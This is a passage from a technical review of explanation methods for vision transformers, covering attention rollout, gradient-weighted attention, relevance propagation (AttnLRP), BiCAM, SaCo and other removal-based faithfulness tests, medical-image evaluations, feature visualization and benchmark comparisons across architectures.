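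The same three researchers had published a more complicated version in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which multiplies the gradient by a relevance score for each attention weight instead of by the weight itself. They tested both versions on the base vision transformer with the ImageNet validation photographs, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve:

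| Map | Most important pixels first (lower is better) | Least important pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Relevance × gradient | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| Attention × gradient | 17.3 | 54.6 |

The two versions did about equally well, so Chefer and colleagues concluded that the relevance scores were unnecessary. Most of the improvement over raw attention seems to come from the weighting rather than from combining layers, because relevance × gradient in the last layer alone scored 18.0 and 52.4.

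### Passing the class score backward through attention

Relevance propagation treats the class score as a fixed amount to share out among the inputs. Its original rules cover weighted sums and functions with one input and one output, but a transformer also multiplies tables together and applies softmax. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supplied rules for these operations:

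- **Weighted sums.** Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. If output j is zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ and has relevance Rⱼ, input i gets wⱼᵢxᵢRⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) from it. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.
- **Functions of one number,** such as ReLU. The relevance passes through unchanged.
- **Products of two tables,** such as attention weights times values. Every output is a sum of products, so the rule first shares the relevance among the products in proportion to their size. Each product then gives half to each of its two factors.
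- **Softmax.** If xᵢ is a scaled match, sᵢ the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the match gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

Transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers in each token. AttnLRP passes relevance through them unchanged, as Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) explain in *HiLRP*, which extends the method to more kinds of transformer.

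The softmax rule comes from approximating softmax by a straight line at the current matches. Softmax gives equal weights when every match is zero, so some of its output does not come from the matches. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a hidden constant. Earlier attempts assigned all the relevance to the matches, which could make the numbers unstable.

In the goldfish example, if each patch's value is a single number, its effect per unit of attention weight, then the head's output is the score itself, 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.17. The product rule gives half of each contribution to the value and half to the attention weight, so the weights receive 0.035, 0.20 and −0.15, a total of 0.085.

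Scaled matches of 1.946 for the water, 0.693 for the scales and 0 for the barbels would produce the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The softmax rule gives the water's match 1.946 × (0.035 − 0.7 × 0.085), or about −0.048. The share is negative because the water does less for the score per unit of attention than the average patch, so attention to the water comes at the expense of something more useful. The scales' match gets about 0.127 and the barbels' match gets 0. Each match is a product of a query and a key, so half of its relevance goes to the class token's query and half to the patch's key:

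| Relevance reaching the patch | Water | Scales | Barbels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through its value | 0.035 | 0.200 | −0.150 |
| Through its key | −0.024 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.263 | −0.150 |

The class token gets another 0.040 and the hidden constant gets 0.006, which brings the sum back to 0.17. This map keeps the evidence against the class, unlike the one from Chefer and colleagues. Relevance also passes through the skip connections and feed-forward layers, which attention maps leave out. Some earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers also left out the feed-forward layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

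Numbers that add up to the score are easier to interpret than a ranking, but the number given to a patch may not equal the change in score from removing that patch. For example, the neuron from the previous section computes ReLU(total − 0.9) and receives 0.5 from each of two patches, so its output is 0.1. The rule for weighted sums assigns 0.5 to each patch and −0.9 to the constant, which add up to 0.1. But removing either patch would lower the output by only 0.1.

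*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier relevance methods for transformers also lose some relevance because they ignore the vectors that encode each token's position. In vision transformers, the relevance is visibly noisy. Achtibat and colleagues reduce this noise by using a variant of the rule for weighted sums that favours positive contributions, though they didn't need this variant for language models.

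They criticize the gradient-weighted maps for leaving out counterevidence and producing checkerboard patterns. Ayyar and colleagues later saw checkerboards in AttnLRP's maps too, and found those maps harder to read than their own.

### What the repairs cost

Unlike rollout, both repairs need a backward pass. In timings by Ayyar and colleagues, AttnLRP took about eight times as long as rollout. SAW, which weights attention by its gradient before applying rollout and so performs nearly the same computation as Chefer and colleagues' method, took about four times as long. The older relevance × gradient version took about 17 times as long.

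The gradient tables are as large as the attention tables, so storing both doubles the memory.

The larger difference may be in programming effort. Chefer and colleagues' method only has to read out the attention layers and their gradients, but relevance propagation needs a rule for every kind of layer. Some newer transformers contain layers for which AttnLRP has no rule.

### Filtering heads and skipping layers

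Several later methods keep the gradient-weighted attention but combine it differently. RFEM, the per-head variant of rollout from Ayyar and colleagues, sets its cut-off a chosen number of standard deviations above each head's mean. RFEM-Class first multiplies each weight by its class gradient. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers compared removing the most relevant regions first with removing the least relevant first. RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 1.26 for a fixed blob at the centre of the image. The scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.7 across photographs, so the order of the top three matters less than their lead over the blob. RFEM-Class took 30 milliseconds, a third of AttnLRP's time.

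*FocusViT* (2026) weights each head separately and leaves out layers that do not improve the map's score on a faithfulness check. This is reasonable, but it makes a good score on a similar check less surprising. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) combines the token vectors at each layer with their gradients and the attention tables.

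### BiCAM and images with two classes

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, returned to aᵢ(u · vᵢ), a patch's contribution to the class score through a single head. Their method, BiCAM, computes this product in the last eight of the network's twelve layers, where u is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output for the class token. It then sums the results over heads and layers and keeps the negative values along with the positive ones, so a map can show an elephant in red and a zebra in blue when the chosen class is "tusker", and the reverse for "zebra".

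BiCAM, however, divides the matches by a "temperature" of 2 before applying softmax, which makes the attention weights more even than the network's own. In the goldfish example, the weights change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The scales then contribute 0.56 and the barbels −0.59, so the evidence against "goldfish" appears stronger than the evidence for it, although it is weaker in the network.

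Su and Luo set the 196 patches of each photograph to zero one by one, once from least to most important and once from most to least. They then subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. A random order should score about 0, because it is just as random in reverse. In the results, "relevance × gradient" is the older method by Chefer and colleagues, not AttnLRP, and AG-CAM is another method that combines attention with class gradients. VOC and COCO are collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object.

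| Images | Measure | Rollout | Relevance × gradient | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Least important first | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| | Most important first | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| | Difference | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| VOC, two classes | Least important first | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| | Most important first | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| | Difference | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
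| COCO, two classes | Difference | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Rollout is somewhat behind on ImageNet and far behind on images with two classes, because it produces the same map for both classes. For example, a photograph might have two elephant patches and two zebra patches, each adding 0.45 to the probability of its own class. A map made for "elephant" ranks the elephant patches first. The area under the elephant probability curve is 0.675 when the least important patches are removed first and 0.225 when the most important are removed first, a difference of 0.45. A map made for "zebra" gives the same difference for its class.

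Rollout has to rank the patches in the same order for both classes, say zebra, elephant, zebra, elephant. The difference is then 0.225 for "zebra" and −0.225 for "elephant", which averages to zero. No other order would do better on average, because removing any patch lowers the output for one class or the other by 0.45. In this example, a map without class information can score above zero only by separating the two animals from the background. Separating the object from the background is often enough on an ordinary ImageNet photograph with one main object.

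The results fit this explanation. On the VOC images, rollout's area was 0.71 when the patches it ranked highest were removed first, compared with 0.47 for BiCAM. Many of rollout's top-ranked patches therefore made little difference to the class in question.

The benefit of keeping negative contributions is less clear. BiCAM beat AG-CAM by only 0.01 on ImageNet, and the gain came entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. Signs should help in this test, because a signed map puts patches that reduce the score at the bottom, and removing them first keeps the score up. A map with only positive values can't distinguish these patches from irrelevant ones.

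Su and Luo also tried other settings on VOC. The difference rose from 0.46 to 0.49 with a temperature of 3, and to 0.47 with all twelve layers. They still chose a temperature of 2 and eight layers, mainly because the maps then overlapped best with the objects. So the published version of BiCAM gives up some measured faithfulness for plausibility. Su and Luo also caution that a negative value means the score would fall with a tiny change in a certain direction, not that the score would rise if the patch were absent.

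### Whether removal tests can recognize a bad map

All of these comparisons depend on removing parts of a photograph, so a fall in the class probability may mean only that the network can't process such an unusual picture. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a linnet, a small bird. The pixels were removed in steps of 10%, in the order given by each of three maps: relevance × gradient, raw attention and random numbers. With all three, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that. The test therefore gave all three maps high scores.

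The problem extended beyond the bird example. Wu and colleagues applied four common removal measures to ten explanation methods and a random map, using three vision transformers and three data sets. On some measures, the random map scored higher than well-regarded methods, including relevance × gradient. Results also depended on the order of removal, with integrated gradients doing best on the three measures that remove the most important pixels first and worst on the one that removes the least important first.

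*HiLRP* describes the opposite difficulty, that some recent transformers are so robust to missing regions that their predictions often don't change. Faithfulness correlation measures how the scores of masked regions relate to the resulting change in the prediction. Its results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method for which it could be calculated.

These findings discredit some removal tests more than others. Wu and colleagues examined measures that remove pixels in one direction only, so a random map can get a respectable score just because removing pixels does damage. Su and Luo subtracted the score for one direction from the score for the other, which cancels much of the effect of that damage and gives random maps an expected score of zero, but the pictures are just as unnatural. Ayyar and colleagues used the one-directional tests to compare seven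 methods on SALICON, a set of photographs with several objects each. All seven had insertion areas between 0.515 and 0.518 and deletion areas between 0.312 and 0.325, so the tests barely distinguished them.

### SaCo: removing one group at a time

Wu and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo:

1. Rank the pixels by their score on the map and divide them into equal groups, usually ten.
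2. Add up the scores in each group.
3. Replace one group with the image's average colour, leave all the others in place, and record how far the network's confidence falls. Repeat this for every group.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If removing the higher-scored group causes at least as large a fall, add the difference between the two groups' scores to a running total. Otherwise subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a result between −1 and 1.

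Suppose a map gives three groups total scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each group lowers the confidence by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. The top group causes the largest fall, so its comparisons with the other two add 0.3 and 0.5. The second group scores higher than the third but causes a smaller fall, so that comparison subtracts 0.2. The result is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6. Random maps should average 0, and in the experiments their average was close to 0.

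Only a tenth of the image is missing at any time, so the pictures stay much closer to photographs. SaCo also takes account of how strongly a map favours one region over another, which an ordinary deletion test ignores. Wu and colleagues used it to measure what gradients and the combination of layers each add to an attention map. These are averages for three vision transformers on ImageNet:

| Attention from | Without gradients | With gradients |
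|---|---|---|
| The last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Using gradients roughly doubles the score, and using all layers raises it less. Chefer and colleagues' simpler method, which uses both, scored highest of the ten methods. Relevance × gradient scored 0.39, Grad-CAM 0.11 and an older form of relevance propagation 0.01. AttnLRP was not among the ten. Even the best method's score is well below 1, and it depends on the size of the groups. It scored 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty, where ATTCAT scored 0.36.

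SaCo can fail when a photograph contains redundant evidence. If either of two patches in different groups is enough for the classifier to recognize a goldfish, removing one group at a time doesn't change its confidence. Every pair of groups then ties, and because the algorithm counts ties as correct, any map gets a perfect score. Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but the score could still depend on tiny differences in confidence. SaCo's results also correlated only weakly with those of the four older measures (0.18 to 0.22). Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that SaCo measures something the others miss. The low correlation is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't show that SaCo is the better measure. SaCo's consistent treatment of random maps is a stronger argument for it.

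### Breast scans and four ways to remove a patch

Researchers can remove a patch from a vision transformer's computation by blocking all attention to the patch's token, so that no other token receives information from it. This avoids painting over the patch. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this method with three ways of painting over patches in breast MRI scans. Their classifier labels a scan as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. It uses DINOv3 to process each slice of a scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. The researchers kept 116 of their 1,022 single-breast scans for testing.

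They removed patches in order from most to least important and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. "Black" and "white" are values more extreme than any in the test scans.

| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
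| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Grad-SAM and gradient rollout both weight attention by class gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. With black paint, the best map beats the random one by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With blocked attention, the gap grows to 0.176. A random map can thus look almost as good as a real one just because of the paint, and the choice of paint also changes which method ranks first. Poolpol and colleagues therefore recommend blocking attention, which avoids strange pixel values, although the network still has fewer patches than usual.

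To test why gradient methods do better than plain attention, Poolpol and colleagues also removed the class information from the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes, using the absolute size of the gradients. With attention blocked, gradient rollout's area rose from 0.336 to 0.409 and Grad-CAM's from 0.336 to 0.475. Ordinary rollout scored 0.413 and last-layer attention 0.407. Without class information, gradient rollout did about as well as the attention methods, and Grad-CAM did clearly worse. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing the class from the effect of losing the sign. The result is consistent with those on images with two classes, where rollout's main handicap was that it produces a single map.

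The classifier was right only 57% of the time. This does not invalidate the results, because an explanation can be faithful to an inaccurate model. But the ranking may differ for a more accurate classifier, and the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and gradient rollout overlap almost completely.

### Medical images with boxes drawn by experts

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, asked instead whether maps mark the diseased area. They used four data sets, showing polyps in the colon, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone abnormalities such as fractures. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images from each. For each data set, the researchers trained four base vision transformers, one from scratch and three pretrained on ImageNet in different ways.

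They scored each map in two ways. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest point falls inside the expert's box. For the overlap score, they drew the tightest box around the top 5% of pixels and divided the area it shared with the expert's box by the area that the two boxes covered together. The gradient method was relevance × gradient. Averaged over the four networks, the results were:

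| Images | Pointing: Grad-CAM | Pointing: last-layer attention | Pointing: relevance × gradient | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Overlap: last-layer attention | Overlap: relevance × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 59% | 74% | 73% | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Breast tumours | 7% | 34% | 29% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Oesophagus | 73% | 91% | 84% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Bones | 49% | 75% | 71% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

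The highest point of the attention map fell on the disease slightly more often, while relevance × gradient covered the diseased area slightly better. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the single most important spot and relevance × gradient for everything else. None of the three methods was much use for breast tumours, where the best average overlap was 0.07.

Grad-CAM came last here, although it was one of the two best methods in the breast MRI study. However, Chung and colleagues measured agreement with experts' boxes, while Poolpol and colleagues measured faithfulness. "Grad-CAM" can also refer to different calculations in a transformer. Chung and colleagues applied it to the last attention layer, as Chefer and colleagues had done, whereas other adaptations treat the patch tokens like a convolutional network's grid of responses.

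The boxes are a weak standard, and Chung and colleagues advise against using them in future work. In the oesophagus and bone images, the boxes were often so large that they included healthy tissue, which raises every method's score. The network trained from scratch on the oesophagus images classified only 69% of them correctly, yet its attention map hit the box in 98%. The network with ordinary ImageNet training classified 85% correctly, but its attention map hit the box in only 88%. *HiLRP* found that on photographs with large, central objects, a blob fixed in the middle regardless of the image's content got a nearly perfect score in the pointing game.

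## How both methods depend on the network's architecture

Activation maximization works on any network that can pass a gradient from the chosen unit back to the pixels, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. The images it produces differ between architectures. Attention rollout works on far fewer networks because it needs attention matrices of a particular shape, which many newer designs don't have.

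### The same search on four networks

Zhu and Cangelosi synthesized images for classes such as "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" on three convolutional networks and the base vision transformer. The images from all four networks had fitting colours and textures, such as red with black spots for the ladybug. Images from MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to be filled with many small ladybugs or butterflies. ResNet50V2's images had sharply separated shapes, while the transformer's were diffuse and lacked clear boundaries.

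Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the transformer's diffuse images to attention, which mixes information from the whole image. But the transformer also has 86 million weights, while the other networks have between 4 and 26 million, and larger networks generally seemed to give more abstract images. Four networks are too few to tell whether attention or size makes the images diffuse, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

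Scores from Görgün and colleagues suggest that differences among transformers can matter more than the difference between transformers and convolutional networks. CLIP correctly classified 17.5% of the MACO images made for a large transformer with 32-pixel patches, but only 3.9% of those made for a similar transformer with 16-pixel patches. The three convolutional networks they tested fell in between, at 7% to 13%.

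### Grid patterns from strides and patches

ResNet-50's later layers add coarser grids to the fine checkerboard caused by the uneven overlap of its first filters. When a 3 × 3 filter moves two positions at a time, it covers the positions along a row alternately once and twice. The 1 × 1 filter on the skip connection at the same point reads only one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient through it. ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its feature maps this way three times, which favours patterns that repeat every 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

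The patches of a vision transformer don't overlap, so this unevenness can't arise at its input. Its grid comes instead from the first step, which multiplies every patch by the same 768 learned patterns. The gradient for a patch is therefore a weighted sum of those patterns, with weights that depend on the patch's token. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, each patch has two pixels, and there is only one pattern, (1, −1). If the weights are 3 for the first patch and 2 for the second, the gradient is (3, −3, 2, −2). The same pattern appears in both patches, and nothing makes the values on either side of the border, −3 and 2, match.

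When Zhu and Cangelosi altered photographs slightly to make a network choose a wrong class, the alterations for the transformer showed such a grid, which was absent or weaker for ResNet50V2. They suggest the patches may be the cause. However, they let each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.05 for the transformer and only 0.01 for ResNet50V2, so any pattern in the transformer's alterations was easier to see.

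Random shifts weaken both kinds of grid because the borders fall on a different part of the image at every step. A shift of one or two pixels would have little effect with 16-pixel patches. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) shifted the image by up to 32 pixels, or two patches, in each direction.

Training also affects the images. Images synthesized from networks trained to resist adversarial changes show less static, and those from one such network helped people more in the forced-choice tests described earlier. This is modest evidence that such training makes the images clearer. Both networks in those tests were ResNet-50s, so a difference between two networks' images may come from their training rather than their architecture.

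### Which parts of a transformer give readable images

Ghiasi and colleagues applied activation maximization to different parts of the base vision transformer. When they targeted queries, keys or values, they got mostly fine, noisy patterns, and the images for early and late layers looked much the same. Targets inside the feed-forward layers gave readable images. Each of these layers expands a token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and shrinks the token back to 768. The researchers maximized one of the 3,072 numbers after GELU, summed over all patches, much as one would sum a channel over all positions in a convolutional network.

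They think the difference arises because 768 numbers are so few that each has to represent several concepts, while 3,072 numbers can represent more concepts separately.

Another possible reason is that queries and keys affect the network only through their dot products, which don't change when both vectors are rotated together. The query (1, 0) and the key (2, 1) have a dot product of 2. After a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and the dot product is still 2. The network would behave identically, but the first number in the query has changed from 1 to 0, so a single number in a query needn't mean anything by itself. GELU acts on each number separately, so the same rotation there would change what the network computes. Width and GELU both differ in this experiment, so it can't show which matters more.

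The choice of target may also explain part of what Zhu and Cangelosi found. For the inner layers of their transformer, they maximized one of the 768 numbers in the token vectors. Ghiasi and colleagues had found that images made by maximizing one of the 768 numbers entering an attention layer were roughly meaningful in early layers but hard to interpret in deeper ones. The choice of target wouldn't explain the diffuse class images, because those were made by maximizing the logit.

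The feed-forward targets worked on a wide range of transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues show images for 38 models, including several versions of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. As in convolutional networks, early layers gave edges and textures, and later layers gave objects. Transformers trained with CLIP also had units for broader themes. For one such unit, the synthesized image resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it included bloody weapons and zombies. More recently, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that sparse-autoencoder features were consistently easier to interpret than single neurons in three transformers, but people made these judgments from photographs and patches instead of synthesized images.

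Ghiasi and colleagues also noticed that images synthesized from transformers had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. To test whether transformers make better use of background information, they covered the box around the object in photographs. Normalized top-five accuracy was 31.6% for the base transformer and 18.7% for ResNet-50. When they covered the background instead, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. The transformer therefore made better use of the background but also needed it less. The corners of the boxes contain some background, but this is still a good example of using synthesized images to form a hypothesis and then testing it with a proper experiment.

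### Why DeepInversion doesn't work on transformers

DeepInversion, one of the methods that VITAL was compared with, depends on batch normalization statistics, the feature means and variances recorded during training, which many convolutional networks store and vision transformers don't. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to recover images resembling the training photographs when only the trained network is available.

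ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers. During training, such a layer measures each channel's mean and variance over the current batch of photographs and uses them to rescale the channel. It also keeps running averages of both, which remain in the finished network. DeepInversion starts from a batch of noise images and searches for images that the network assigns to the chosen classes, with the usual penalties on pixel values and an extra one:

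Σₗ ‖μₗ − stored meanₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ − stored varianceₗ‖

Here μₗ and σ²ₗ are the means and variances of the channels in layer l over the synthesized batch. Suppose a layer has one channel, with a stored mean of 0.4 and variance of 0.9. If the current images are full of copies of one pattern, the mean might be 1.2 and the variance 2.5. The penalty is then 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4, and the search has to produce fewer copies to reduce it.

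Yin and colleagues tested how much information the stored statistics contain by training a new network only on synthesized images. The original network was a ResNet-34 with 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When the images were synthesized without any penalty, the new network reached 13.6% on real photographs, barely above guessing. The usual penalties on pixels raised its accuracy to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%.

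Different patterns of responses can still have the same mean and variance. For example, (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 2.73) do, although the first feature fills half the positions and the second is concentrated in a quarter of them. The statistics also describe batches, so a single image may not match them well. Görgün and colleagues found that CLIP correctly classified 29.9% of the ResNet-50 images that DeepInversion generated in batches of 64, but only 4.7% of those it generated one at a time.

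Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance for each token of each image and stores neither, so DeepInversion has no stored statistics to match. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that also uses layer normalization, has the same problem, so attention is not the cause.

*InvCoSS* (2025), which trains networks on one kind of medical image after another, gets around this by running the whole training set through the finished transformer once and recording the statistics of its layers. Someone who downloads a transformer without its training data can't do this. VITAL needs only a few dozen reference photographs.

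### Where attention rollout is undefined

Rollout multiplies the attention tables of all layers and reads off the class token's row. The tables have to cover the same tokens in every layer, and attention has to be the only way that tokens exchange information. Nishankar and colleagues tested eight networks, and only the base vision transformer met these conditions:

| Network | How positions exchange information | What rollout lacks |
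|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Every token attends to every token | Nothing |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | Attention weights |
| Swin-B | Attention inside windows, which shift between layers | A table for all tokens, a class token |
| PVT-v2 | Tokens attend to a smaller, downsampled set | A square table, a class token |
| MaxViT-S | Attention in local blocks and across a sparse grid | A table for all tokens, a class token |
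| MobileViT-v2 | A mixture of convolution and attention | Weights for the convolutions, a class token |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Linear attention | A stored table, a class token |

Swin usually cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which gives 3,136 tokens. In the first layer, each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window, so each head has 64 small attention tables instead of one large one. Swin merges groups of four tokens into one three times, which changes the size of the tables. It then averages the final grid of tokens to classify the image, so it has no class token whose row could serve as the map.

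In PVT-v2, the attention tables have the wrong shape for rollout. If 16 tokens attend to 4 downsampled ones, the table has 16 rows and 4 columns. Rollout requires averaging it with a 16 × 16 identity matrix, which is impossible because the shapes differ.

Linear attention avoids the table altogether. It replaces softmax with a function φ that it applies to the queries and keys separately, and apart from a scaling factor it computes

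φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀ V)

starting with the brackets. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of length 16, the brackets contain 256 numbers, whereas a table of attention weights would contain a million.

Someone could still extend rollout to some of these networks. For Swin, this would mean putting the window tables into one large table with zeros elsewhere, treating each merger as an equal average of four tokens, and averaging the rows of the final grid. But Swin merges tokens using learned weights, so the equal average would be another assumption, in addition to the 50% weight that rollout already assumes for the skip connections. This benchmark also limited AttnLRP to the base transformer, for lack of suitable rules.

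Even networks that have a class token can differ in which layers matter. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token out of the first eleven layers of the base transformer and inserted it, without any information from the photograph, before the twelfth and last. The network still classified 78.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. The last layer alone can therefore collect most of the information needed for classification, which supports using attention maps from that layer. However, the base transformer may gather this information earlier when the class token is present from the start. In the giant DINOv2, by contrast, the class token is almost finished by the second-to-last layer.

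### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 explanation methods to the eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. These are some of the results for the base vision transformer, the only one with rollout maps:

| Map | Highest point inside the object's box | Change when the image changes slightly | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.61 | – | – |
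| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 2.69 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.71 |

Rollout was the most stable method but located objects little better than a random point. Its low concentration helps explain both results, because a map that is nearly the same everywhere has little room to change, and its highest point may depend on tiny differences. Stability alone does not make a map informative, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing. The size of rollout's lead in stability is uncertain, because a second implementation of Grad-CAM gave an average change of 0.27 instead of 1.94.

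The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. One of its two measures could not separate the methods. Rollout scored lowest on the other measure for the base transformer (−0.12), but the differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods that run on every network by how well they locate objects, then compared the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. The rankings exclude rollout, which ran on only one network.

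The correlation may understate how well the rankings transfer, because eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50 and their order depends on very small differences. But some changes were too large for near-ties to explain. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below the score for a random point. EfficientViT's final grid is as fine as Swin's, but its responses varied only about half as much from place to place. Nishankar and colleagues think linear attention spreads the information so evenly that Grad-CAM's peak can land away from the object. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million weights, and the study doesn't separate the effects of size and architecture.

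High scores can also be misleading. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, but only 51% of the map's total brightness lay inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% expected by chance. No method exceeded 60% on this stricter measure for any network, and the researchers didn't compute it for rollout.

Grad-CAM has its own grid artifact on these networks. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT end in a 7 × 7 grid, so their Grad-CAM maps show blocks 32 pixels wide. The blocks come from this grid, though a viewer might mistake those on a Swin map for its attention windows. PVT-v2 has no such windows, and its maps show the same blocks.

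### Rollout on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues got a much better result for rollout. They trained four networks to recognize nine patterns, including "no defect", on 64-by-64-pixel maps of semiconductor wafers, and paired each network with the explanation that seemed to suit it. They hypothesized that an explanation is more faithful when it uses the same numbers the network uses to pass information toward its decision.

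Over three training runs, rollout on a small vision transformer had an average deletion score of 0.211, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on a small Swin, 0.495 on a ResNet-18 with attention gates and 0.525 on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. Rollout had the best score on eight of the nine patterns. The transformer was the least accurate of the four networks, but the deletion scores ranked in the same order on the 140 wafers that all four classified correctly.

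The next table gives the results from one training run per network. It includes two controls, a random order and RISE, which ran the network 4,000 times on each wafer.

| Network and its usual map | Usual map, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual map, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Small Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
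| ResNet-18 with gates, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Deletion scores from different networks are hard to compare without random scores as a baseline, because a network that loses confidence easily gets a low score with any map. Here the four networks had almost equal scores under random deletion, so rollout's advantage comes from its choice of pixels. Grad-CAM did about as badly as random order on both convolutional networks. Resolution probably contributed, since Swin's last grid has only 2 × 2 positions on such small images, while rollout has 16 × 16.

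RISE beat every other map by a wide margin, so using a network's own attention doesn't guarantee the most faithful explanation. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image with zeros, and the test removes pixels in much the same way.

Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the small transformer, where it scored 0.492, close to random. This suggests that rollout's success isn't due to the transformer alone, but the comparison may be unfair to Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues targeted the last encoder layer, and an example map in their paper is blank. If they used the patch tokens that leave that layer, the map would be blank because the classifier uses only the class token at that point, so the patch tokens have a gradient of zero. Nishankar and colleagues avoided the problem by using the tokens as they enter the last layer.

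Last-layer attention is a safer comparison. It scored 0.367 on the same transformer, so combining all the layers clearly helped.

The choice of fill mattered as much as the choice of map. When Jia and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, the two transformers went from the best scores to the worst. Zero is the value of the empty background on a wafer map, so zero fill removes a defect completely. Blurring can leave part of a compact cluster of defects visible, so the network may still recognize it. Zero fill therefore seems better for wafers, but rollout's lead holds only with that fill.

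### How both studies can be right

Nishankar and colleagues mainly tested whether a map's brightest point lies on the object, while Jia and colleagues tested whether removing the bright pixels lowers the network's confidence. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other.

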